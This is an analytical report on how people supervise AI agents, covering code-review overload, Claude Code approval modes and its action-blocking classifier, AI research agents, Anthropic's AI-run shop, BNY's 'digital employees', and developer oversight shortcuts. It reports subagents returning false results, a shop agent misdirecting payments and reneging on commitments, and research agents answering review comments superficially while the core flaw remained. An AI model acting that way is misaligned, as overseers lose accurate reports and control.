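*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can inspect and comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. It is much like a draft that a junior gives a manager to review.

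The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

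AI's share of the increase is less certain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. He et al. compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI use had raised output by about 46%. The immediate increase was about 12%, and the rest built up as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods, which compared users only with developers who had not yet started, gave average increases of 14 to 18%, which could be due to chance.

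The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and none of its employees is an author. Because the company is anonymous, outsiders can't check the figures against other information about it. It also did not limit spending on AI tools, and by April 2026 one tool alone cost $856 per developer per month, up from $42 the previous July. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what an average company could expect.

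### Twice as much work for each reviewer

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human review also became thinner. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these rounded percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

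| What a human reviewer did | Before the mandate | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, so they were still doing careful work. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and dealt with the extra work by approving it without comment or letting it go unreviewed.

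A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, so the lack of comments doesn't prove carelessness. The logs don't show how long anyone spent reading, because they record only elapsed time, which includes the hours a change waits while the reviewer does something else.

By that measure, review got slower. After the mandate, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. They also received about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. Before the surge in volume, the slowest tenth of changes that received a review with comments took at least 63 hours from first draft to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

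This delay was not visible in the company's overall figures. Among all merged changes, the cut-off for the slowest tenth rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026. It fell because more changes skipped detailed human review, including some that the company had begun to send through AI review and automatic approval. A manager who saw only the overall figures might have concluded that reviewers had caught up.

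### Why flat reverts do not show that quality held

He and colleagues looked for signs that worse code was getting through review. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, but the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality when reviewers have become less demanding or been replaced by software.

Reverts are more informative. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it broke something. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. If AI had introduced a flood of changes that crashed the product, reverts would probably have grown faster than other work. He and his colleagues reasonably take the lower share as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

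An unchanged revert rate is weak evidence that quality stayed the same, because a faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Suppose that 4% of changes are faulty, people notice half of the faults, and they revert half of the changes where they notice one. Reverts then equal 1% of changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter of the faults, reverts still equal 1%, while the share of changes with an unnoticed fault triples from 2% to 6%.

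Less human review could have this effect on some kinds of fault. A function that gives staff access to records they shouldn't see may cause no complaint for years, and a careful reader of the code may be the only person likely to find it. By contrast, customers will soon report a payment page that doesn't load, whoever reviewed the code.

Even if the error rate stayed constant, more changes would mean more errors for the company to deal with and more faults for customers. If 2% of changes contain a hidden fault, 100 changes contain two and 310 contain about six.

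The records of bug fixes are ambiguous too. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer were an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues checked what developers did in the week after their AI-authored changes were merged. The developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, but also about five points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were simply busier. The check misses any bug that a colleague fixed or that surfaced more than two weeks later.

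The company could get a better answer by taking a random sample of merged changes, some reviewed by people and some only by AI, and paying experienced engineers to search them thoroughly for faults. It could also trace each serious incident to the change that caused it and note who, if anyone, had read that change.

### From more code to more software

After a change is merged, more work remains before customers can use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked work past the merge, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier and compared how their activity changed.

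The tools fall into successive generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types and raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone until the task is done brought it to 180%. The closer the measure came to a finished product, the smaller the gain was:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
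|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and prepare the release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI-produced input and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on the two inputs (a simplification for this example), the production formula is

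output = [½ × (AI input)^−3 + ½ × (human input)^−3]^(−1/3).

If AI input and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the AI input raises output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%, because human effort becomes the only constraint. Doubling both inputs would double output. A firm in this position gains much more from helping its people review and decide faster than from a faster agent.

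Demirer and colleagues derived the estimate from the same shrinking gains it is supposed to explain, so it is not independent proof that people are the bottleneck. Some of the shrinkage could come from counting releases, because a team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as much into each version without releasing more often. But their figures from four app marketplaces show a similar pattern. The number of new apps rose overall, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

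The authors work at universities, but some of the data came from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools. The results do little to promote that tool. The data cover mainly public projects and leave out most of the software that banks and other companies write for their own use. The study measures software quality only indirectly, through downloads and ratings, so it can't show whether human reviewers were stopping bad code or only delaying good code.

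### Does supervision become looser or better aimed?

Records from AI tools can show how closely people watch an agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but they could turn this off and let it act without approval.

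The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

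These users have moved from something like what hospitals call direct supervision of residents to something like indirect supervision. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest pessimistic explanation, that people just stop watching, but it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, ten of them wrong, and the user interrupts nine times. The interruption rate is 9% whether eight of those interruptions stop a wrong step, which would be well-aimed supervision, or only one does, which is about what the user would achieve by picking steps at random.

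Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes mistakes more often. People who had a bad experience early on may never reach 750 sessions, so the most experienced group would consist mainly of people for whom the agent had worked well. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users who prefer to give the agent more independence and change the setting as they become familiar with it.

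A user who interrupts an agent after seeing a badly edited file can restore the old version, but interrupting is too late if the agent has already deleted a customer database. An entrustment in medicine covers one kind of task, whereas a user who turns off approvals may be trusting the agent with everything it does in that session.

Anthropic has since built a distinction between reversible and irreversible actions into Claude Code. According to its August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier, rather than the user, now checks each action by default on several plans. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Later figures on automatic approval will therefore be a weaker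 measure of users' trust, since many users will never have chosen the setting.

Anthropic's study suggests that users give agents less independence than the agents could handle. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers feel comfortable giving it more freedom. To check the finding, a deployer would need to compare how much damage agents did in sessions with and without manual approval, on tasks of similar difficulty, but approval and interruption rates don't measure that damage.

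### Research projects with and without steering

Research projects are harder to delegate than programming, because a computer can test much of a programmer's work, but somebody has to judge whether a research question has been answered. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the character of the data going into a model.

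Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own computing and additional money for experiments. An author of each original paper graded the result as a conference reviewer would. The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both reviewers rejected them with confidence.

The agents did all of the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. People patched one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the research itself.

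The agents lacked judgement about the research. One planned to spend about 42 hours exploring different methods but settled on one after five hours. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

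These projects also give some evidence on whether AI agents learn from correction. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started again, although they had the time and money to do so. A supervisor who saw only the revised drafts would have found an answer to each comment and might have missed that the main problem was still there.

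The agents were better at reporting failure. At the original deadline, they submitted completion reports that rated their own papers a "Weak Reject". Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look stronger. In five cases, a subagent (a helper assigned part of the work by the main agent) reported false results. The main agent caught all five because it had been instructed to double-check. However, the agents had to produce a paper and could not hand the project back.

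Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the tests. They published the reviews and many of the logs so others can check their work. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same failures appeared, though newer models may do better.

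OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about its own staff's use of agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

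In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 70% of all such tasks (a hypothetical figure), they would have completed fewer than 35% successfully without help. OpenAI also doesn't distinguish a one-line clarification from a correction that rescued the project, though these would make very different demands on a supervisor.

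An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. In research, these may include much of the work that is hardest to check. OpenAI also set its own goal, chose the definition and measured the result, and it sells the agents. It acknowledges that its measurements are preliminary and that faster coding may not speed up research as much.

Differences in the tasks and supervision may help reconcile the two accounts. OpenAI's researchers chose the questions, gave the agents well-defined tasks and stepped in when necessary. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an open question and almost no guidance. Some of the interventions at OpenAI may have supplied the judgement that the two rejected papers lacked. A useful follow-up would give agents the same research question with and without an experienced supervisor, and record how many hours the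 supervisor needed to get a publishable result.

### An AI shopkeeper with an AI manager

If human supervision is the bottleneck, a firm may be tempted to put another AI system in charge. Anthropic tried this in *Project Vend* (2025), in which an AI agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people stocked the shelves.

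In the first phase, Claudius worked without an AI manager and lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and let staff talk it into discounts. One employee asked whether a staff discount made sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed with the employee and said it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A manager would reasonably expect a human shopkeeper to remember such a conversation.

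In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions required its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. By these measures alone, the AI manager would look like a success.

But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount cost only part of it. Cash approved about eight of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite Cash, its chief executive. Anthropic thinks the two agents had many of the same blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model.

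An employee asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions at a price fixed months in advance. Claudius saw nothing wrong with it, and Cash was enthusiastic and began to draft the terms. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The second check added nothing because neither agent had thought of the law.

In the research projects, by contrast, the main agent did catch its subagents' false results. This may be because it could compare a reported result with the data behind it, whereas Cash had to judge whether a favour to a customer was wise, and was as inclined to please as the agent making the request. Two small projects can't settle this, but they suggest that a second AI system is more useful when it has something independent to check against.

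Procedures helped the shop more than the manager did. Anthropic made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery estimates. Anthropic also kept control of payments, so a person had to approve every purchase.

Anthropic developed the model, ran the shop and wrote the report, although it published embarrassing failures as well as progress. During the second phase, it changed the models, tools, instructions and management without running a comparison shop, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Many customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick the agent, and some of the improvement came after they had grown tired of asking for discounts.

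## What organisations say they do: company accounts, interviews and surveys

Anthropic put an AI manager over its AI shopkeeper, whereas BNY, a New York bank that holds assets and processes payments for other financial institutions, gives each of its agents a human manager. BNY's executives have often described this arrangement in some detail, but they mostly describe policy, so their accounts can't show how carefully someone checks the two-hundredth payment of the day. Interviews with people who supervise agents give a better picture of actual practice, but they also rely on self-reports.

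### BNY's digital employees

BNY calls its agents "digital employees". Its chief executive, Robin Vince, said in Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* that each one can combine several agents. Each has its own login and email address, so it can work in the bank's systems much as a person would. Microsoft, which supplies BNY with cloud computing and AI software, says each also has an employee number in the corporate directory and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

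BNY had 134 digital employees in early 2026, according to Picker and Shah's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*, and over 140 in August, according to Axios' *BNY CEO tells incoming analysts to embrace AI* (2026). But a BNY executive gives the number as 160 in The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices*.

It is unclear whether BNY's 140 digital employees are distinct types or copies of a few types. Bousquette (2025), in *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking*, reported that the bank had created two types, one to repair security weaknesses in code and one to validate payment instructions, and that each could run as a few dozen copies. If the 140 are copies, they might do only a handful of different jobs, but if they are types, several thousand copies could be at work. The workload of a manager who oversees nine of them could therefore vary greatly depending on which BNY is counting.

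### What people at BNY check

Microsoft's account of a payments agent at BNY is the fullest description of a single agent's job. If a cross-border payment lists an address in "York" without a valid country code, the agent uses a mapping service to work out whether this York is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, corrects the code and submits the payment for a person to review. BNY deliberately kept the task narrow because misrouting can delay a very large transfer.

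According to Microsoft, a validation that used to take five or six minutes now takes less than 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. Microsoft doesn't say whether the 30 seconds include the human review. A reviewer who spends a few seconds on each payment could catch an implausible correction, such as a British bank paired with an Australian address, but probably wouldn't look up the address. The fall in open investigations also doesn't show how many wrong corrections reviewers approved.

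Two other digital employees also hand their work to a human manager. One reads clients' questions about payments, collects the relevant records and drafts a reply for the manager to review. The other, which Bousquette describes, finds a weakness in the bank's software and writes a repair for the manager to approve.

In Business Chief's *BNY CEO*, Vince imagines a digital employee telling the person responsible for a process that it has done three-quarters of the work in ten minutes instead of two weeks. If those three-quarters used to take ten working days, the remaining quarter would still take a person more than three days. The whole job would then get done about four times as fast, and a faster agent would hardly change that.

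Picker and Shah report that Rachel Lewis, BNY's head of payment operations, oversees nine digital employees as well as thousands of people. She appears to answer for the agents while other people check what they produce. BNY's payments team used to make thousands of manual corrections a day, and an executive with thousands of staff can't be checking each one. Microsoft also mentions "reviewers" who send work back. Nine is therefore probably not her span of control in the economists' sense.

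A fair count would include those other people's time. If the agent made 3,000 corrections a day and each took 20 seconds to review, the bank would need almost 17 hours of review a day, or about two full-time reviewers.

### How BNY judges an agent's performance

Almazora reports Vince as saying that the human manager trains the digital employee, controls the quality of its work and gives it something "like a performance review, if you will". According to Microsoft, managers follow a live dashboard that shows how much work the agent has processed, how long it took, which transactions it missed and how often reviewers approved the result.

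These measures would quickly reveal an agent that had stopped working or whose output reviewers kept rejecting, but not a wrong correction that a reviewer approved, because the dashboard would record it as a success. The bank would have to recheck a sample of approved payments to find such errors. It may well do so, but its executives haven't published any results.

Microsoft writes that reviewers were sending back some of the payment agent's responses, and that the team concluded the responses were correct but the reviewers were used to the old way of working. The team responded with "coaching, recalibration, retraining", but Microsoft does not make clear how much of this was for the agent and how much for the reviewers. If the team was right, the reviewers were wasting time. But coaching reviewers to reject less would raise the approval rate even if the agent had not improved, and might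 also teach them to let real errors through.

The people who judge an agent may also have a stake in its success. According to Business Chief, Lewis told Business Insider that the employee who suggests a digital employee gets to build it. This makes good use of staff who know the process, but someone else should decide whether the agent works.

BNY has also not insisted on measuring benefits in advance. Its chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, told The Stack (2025) that many organisations get stuck because they want an exact dollar or productivity value before they deploy an AI system. Going ahead without one probably helped BNY deploy agents quickly, but it makes later claims of success harder to test if nobody first measured the speed and error rate of the old process.

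### Access, records and accountability

Russell told Bousquette that each copy of a digital employee works within one team, so none has broad access to the bank's information. As described, this is one of BNY's strongest safeguards, because it limits the damage even when a reviewer overlooks a mistake. A proposed agent also has to pass sixteen steps of review boards, compliance checks and risk evaluations before it starts work.

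In June 2025, BNY planned to give its digital employees email and access to Microsoft Teams so that they could contact their managers about problems they couldn't solve. By October, the digital employees had email addresses. BNY has not published how often they have asked their managers for help, or how often they should have.

Michael Demissie, the bank's head of applied AI, says in Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* that every action is "fully auditable" and that the system logs the agent's rationale. A log of actions lets an investigator trace which payment the agent changed and when, but the logged rationale is weaker evidence because an agent's explanation of its work can be wrong.

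*Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) quotes with approval Russell's statement that accountability "always remains with our people". The same principle applies in auditing, but an audit firm can name the partner who answers for the work. If a corrected payment went to the wrong York, "our people" could mean the reviewer who approved it, the agent's manager, the team that built the agent or the boards that let it start work. BNY may have settled internally which of them would be accountable, but its public statements don't specify this.

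News reports on the digital employees mostly relay what BNY's executives say. Two of the more detailed accounts come from Microsoft, which is a supplier to the bank, and Forrester, a research and advisory firm that worked with the bank for months on a case study. Vince sits on the board of OpenAI, whose models BNY uses. Forrester presents 21% growth in pre-tax income as a sign that the strategy works, but a bank's income also depends on markets, interest rates and its clients' business. No outsider appears to have published an error rate for the digital employees or a test of their access limits. Bank examiners may have looked at both, though such examinations are normally confidential.

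### Drafts that a banker has to finish

According to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, AI agents at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, gather information from annual reports, industry research and internal records and write the first draft of a credit memo. The relationship manager or credit risk manager then does further research with the agents and adds what she knows about the client and the industry. DBS tried this with 150 employees before extending it to about 1,500.

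BNY's payment reviewer can approve a correction or send it back, while the DBS banker has to turn the draft into a finished memo. She might know that the borrower's founder is about to retire and, while adding this, notice that the agent's forecast assumes the founder will stay. Having to add to the draft gives her a reason to read it closely. But the draft also determines what she sees first, and she may build a careful argument on a wrong figure.

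DBS says credit memos and related work take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and it wants to cut this by at least 30%. In a 40-hour week, a 30% cut would take a banker at the upper end from 16 hours of credit work to about 11. DBS has not reported whether the pilot met this target. The target is modest compared with BNY, which claims to have cut the time for a payment validation by at least 90%, but it would leave the banker several hours a week to check the draft.

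Other banks have made fewer commitments. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer told Bousquette in 2025 that how much access an agent should have was still an open question, to be decided case by case. Almazora reports that Morgan Stanley has promised to keep agents under human oversight "at all times" and to give them no autonomy over portfolio decisions. Oversight "at all times" could mean that a person watches the agent work, or only that someone is responsible for it while it works.

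### How developers say they oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers about their working practices for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). All but one used programming agents several times a week at work, and most had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. Microsoft sells programming agents, and the sample is too small to show how common a habit is. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they predate today's agents.

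The developers described four forms of oversight. The first was setting limits before the agent starts. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another called the agent's file of standing instructions "the most important asset" in the project. Others left the default settings unchanged. One used an agent that a different team had set up, and could not choose which model it ran on.

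Next, many developers planned the work with the agent and broke it into pieces small enough to test separately. One had learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project and forgot it hours later. Developers found it hard to judge how much to specify in their instructions. In one participant's example, the instructions describe a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent writes code for exactly that journey, whereas an experienced programmer would realise that the program also needs the length of the stop.

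The developers rarely watched the agent live, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. Those who noticed trouble often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt agents more often, since a user can react to a warning sign without following every step.

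Correcting an agent partway through a task was unreliable. One developer said they stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again, because a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track". A human junior who has misunderstood the task can usually change course after a conversation and keep the good parts of the work.

The fourth form, reviewing finished work, came up most often. How thoroughly developers reviewed the work depended on what the code was for. One developer approved every line, because colleagues in meetings might make decisions that rely on knowing exactly what the code does. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. AS 1201 similarly lets audit partners match supervision to the risk.

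Each correction also adds to the reviewing, because an agent fixing one fault may change other parts of the program, so the developer has to read everything again. Suppose a full review takes an hour and the work needs two rounds of corrections. Reviewing the agent's work would take three hours in total, compared with 80 minutes for a junior who changed only the marked passages, if each recheck took ten minutes. Software that highlights changes helps, but a change can still break something elsewhere in the program.

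### The shortcuts developers take

The developers had adopted four shortcuts because they had more code than they could read closely. The interviews didn't measure how many mistakes these shortcuts let through, so the errors in the table are illustrative examples.

| Shortcut | An error it could miss |
|---|---|
| Judging the work by the plan agreed with the agent | The agent departs from the plan while it works |
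| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests omit a case, or the agent misunderstood the task when it wrote both the tests and the code |
| Skimming the code or the agent's summary of it | A wrong detail in a section that looks familiar |
| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar field | A mistake that only someone who knows the field would recognise |

Tests can be the best of these shortcuts, because they may provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. One participant argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests fully captured what the product's designers wanted. People would then have to review the tests as carefully as they would have reviewed the code. If a contract sets a 12% annual interest rate and the agent treats it as monthly in both the code and the test, the code will pass.

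The fourth shortcut is the most worrying for a supervisor. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go. Auditors have a similar problem with specialists employed by their own firm, and under AS 1201 they compare the specialists' findings with other evidence. Another participant gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is a useful check only to the extent that the two agents make different mistakes.

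Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. This is fair, because supervisors of human juniors don't read everything either. But a developer would have to do a full review now and then to find out how many errors a shortcut lets through.

People can also rely on AI too little. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* describes a ten-month trial in which 45 cybersecurity analysts asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. Only 4% of these sought an explicit recommendation, and the analysts mostly kept the decisions for themselves. This finding comes from usage records, not from the analysts' own accounts. But the total averages less than two questions per analyst a week, and some analysts used the system little after an isolated error or refusal. GPT-4 was also acting as an adviser, and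 advice is easier to ignore than an agent's finished work waiting for approval.

### What surveys ask about responsibility

Surveys could show how common these arrangements and problems are, but the results depend heavily on the questions. Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and the United Kingdom in 2025. ITPro reports that a third of respondents had "no idea who to contact when an AI-related issue arose". Six in ten respondents who managed agents said that confidently wrong output made their jobs harder.

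A sample of this size is large enough for a rough estimate if Asana chose its respondents well. The wording is a bigger problem, because an "AI-related issue" could be a forgotten password or a false figure in a client's report. A worker who doesn't know whom to call about either may still know that she is responsible for the report.

ITPro treats Wharton's 2025 report on AI adoption as support for the first survey. In that report, a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI, such as a chief AI officer. The two surveys measure different things, so the matching fractions are probably a coincidence. A company could have a chief AI officer but nobody accountable for the agent that drafts its contracts.

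Neither result shows who is accountable for an agent's errors. A better survey could ask about particular agents, putting the same question to each agent's reviewer, its manager and the person who built it: who would have to answer if a mistake reached a client? The share of agents for which all three gave the same name would be much more informative about accountability than answers to a general question about AI.

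Executives' attitudes are an even weaker guide. In a 2025 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG that Ferrazzi and Smith cite, 76% of executives saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. This doesn't show how their firms check the AI's work, and most executives probably don't review it themselves. Ferrazzi and Smith, who advise companies on teamwork, argue that the same agent may need to be supervised as closely as an intern on a new task but much less on a routine one. This is similar to how doctors entrust tasks to residents, but Ferrazzi and Smith support their argument with examples rather than measurements.

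McKinsey's figures give some idea of how many companies face these questions. The Irish Times reports that in August 2026 agents were in wide use at 40% of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Its figures also count companies, so a company whose agents only sort invoices counts as much as one whose agents draft legal advice.

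### Whether managing agents should count as management

Many firms set managers' pay and rank partly by how many people report to them. The Irish Times column, which first appeared in the *Financial Times*, is about what should happen when agents replace those people. Kit Krugman, who runs human resources at the software company Altana, expects firms to rethink pay, because if everyone manages agents, everyone could claim to be a manager. The specialists in the column agreed that no existing manager would take a pay cut for halving her staff and deploying several dozen agents.

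Employees who weren't managers before seem to have fared worse. Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots*, which draws on Business Insider's reporting, describes people who now assign work to agents, check it and remain accountable for it without a raise or a new title. Both articles rely on a few interviews, so they can't show how common either outcome is.

Estimates of how many agents a person can manage vary, partly because they count different things:

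| Who manages the agents | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rachel Lewis at BNY | 9 | Digital employees in her department, whose work other people appear to review |
| Engineers at the AI start-up Daytona | About 5 each | The average per engineer, according to the chief executive |
| Brian Elliott, an adviser on the future of work | 2 or 3 | Agents he runs himself at the same time |

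Elliott has heard people say that engineers should run ten agents at once, which he calls a "massive load cognitively". Researchers have named this kind of overload "AI brain fry". Sinda Khenine, an engineer at Electrolux who manages both people and agents, finds that agents can be more demanding than people. She has to set them up, watch their progress and decide whether to accept the result or run them again.

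This work takes time that a firm may not have planned for. If an engineer has five agents, each agent delivers two pieces of work a day, and each piece takes half an hour to review, she spends five hours a day reviewing. If her employer still expects a full day's engineering from her, she has a strong reason to skim. At the software company that doubled its output, reviewers under similar time pressure approved much more work without comment.

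The argument for calling this management is that the engineer is responsible for the agents' work. An engineer with five agents assigns work, judges the results and answers for mistakes in decisions she didn't make, as managers are paid to do. The job is narrower than managing five people because she doesn't have to hire her agents, keep up their morale or develop their careers. An accountant also answers for a spreadsheet's output without being called its manager, but the spreadsheet only applies the formulas she gave it, whereas the engineer has to discover what choices an agent made before she can judge them.

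A firm should therefore count the supervision of agents in full when it plans workloads, and reward it according to the responsibility involved. Paying by the number of agents would be a mistake, because that number is arbitrary and people would be encouraged to start agents that nobody needs. At BNY, for example, each digital employee can contain several agents and run as dozens of copies. The hours of review and the losses a missed error could cause are better measures of the job.

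Supervising agents is hardest for staff at the start of their careers. Microsoft writes that BNY is preparing for fewer people at the base of the organisation and more in analytical roles in the middle, although it still hires thousands of people a year. *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that more than half of BNY's employees are already building agents. A new analyst may therefore have to check an agent's work before doing much of that work herself. In the mammogram experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the worst at rejecting wrong suggestions. Making a new analyst the only reviewer saves a senior person's time, but the checking may be much weaker.

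## Court decisions and failures: who was held responsible

BNY says its people remain accountable for its AI agents, but it hasn't said publicly which people. When a mistake leads to a dispute, somebody has to decide who was responsible. Most decisions so far concern lawyers who cited nonexistent cases. A few other disputes involve customers, clients and software users. Many of the AI systems were chatbots rather than agents, but courts and companies still had to work out who should have checked their output.

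### Five cases that nobody could find

In *Ayinde*, a man challenged the London Borough of Haringey for not housing him while it reviewed his application. His barrister cited five decisions that did not exist, one under the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council had to provide housing during a review, although the statute only allows it to.

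In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), Dame Victoria Sharp, one of England's most senior judges, could not establish where a barrister's fake citations had come from. The barrister denied using AI for research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. In the court's view, either she had included fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue.

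The barrister was a pupil, or trainee, so several people had some responsibility for her work. She said nobody checked anything she wrote in the second six months of her training. Her chambers, the group of barristers that trained her, disputed that it had supervised her badly. The charity that hired her, Haringey Law Centre, did not normally check barristers' citations because it relied on their expertise.

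The law centre then missed a clear warning. The council's lawyer wrote in February 2025 that he couldn't find the five cases, and two weeks later he wrote that they did not exist. A paralegal at the law centre repeatedly asked the barrister for copies. The barrister eventually sent a draft reply that dismissed the problem as citation errors, and asked the paralegal or her supervising solicitor to review it. The solicitor told the paralegal to change "I" and "me" to "we" and send it.

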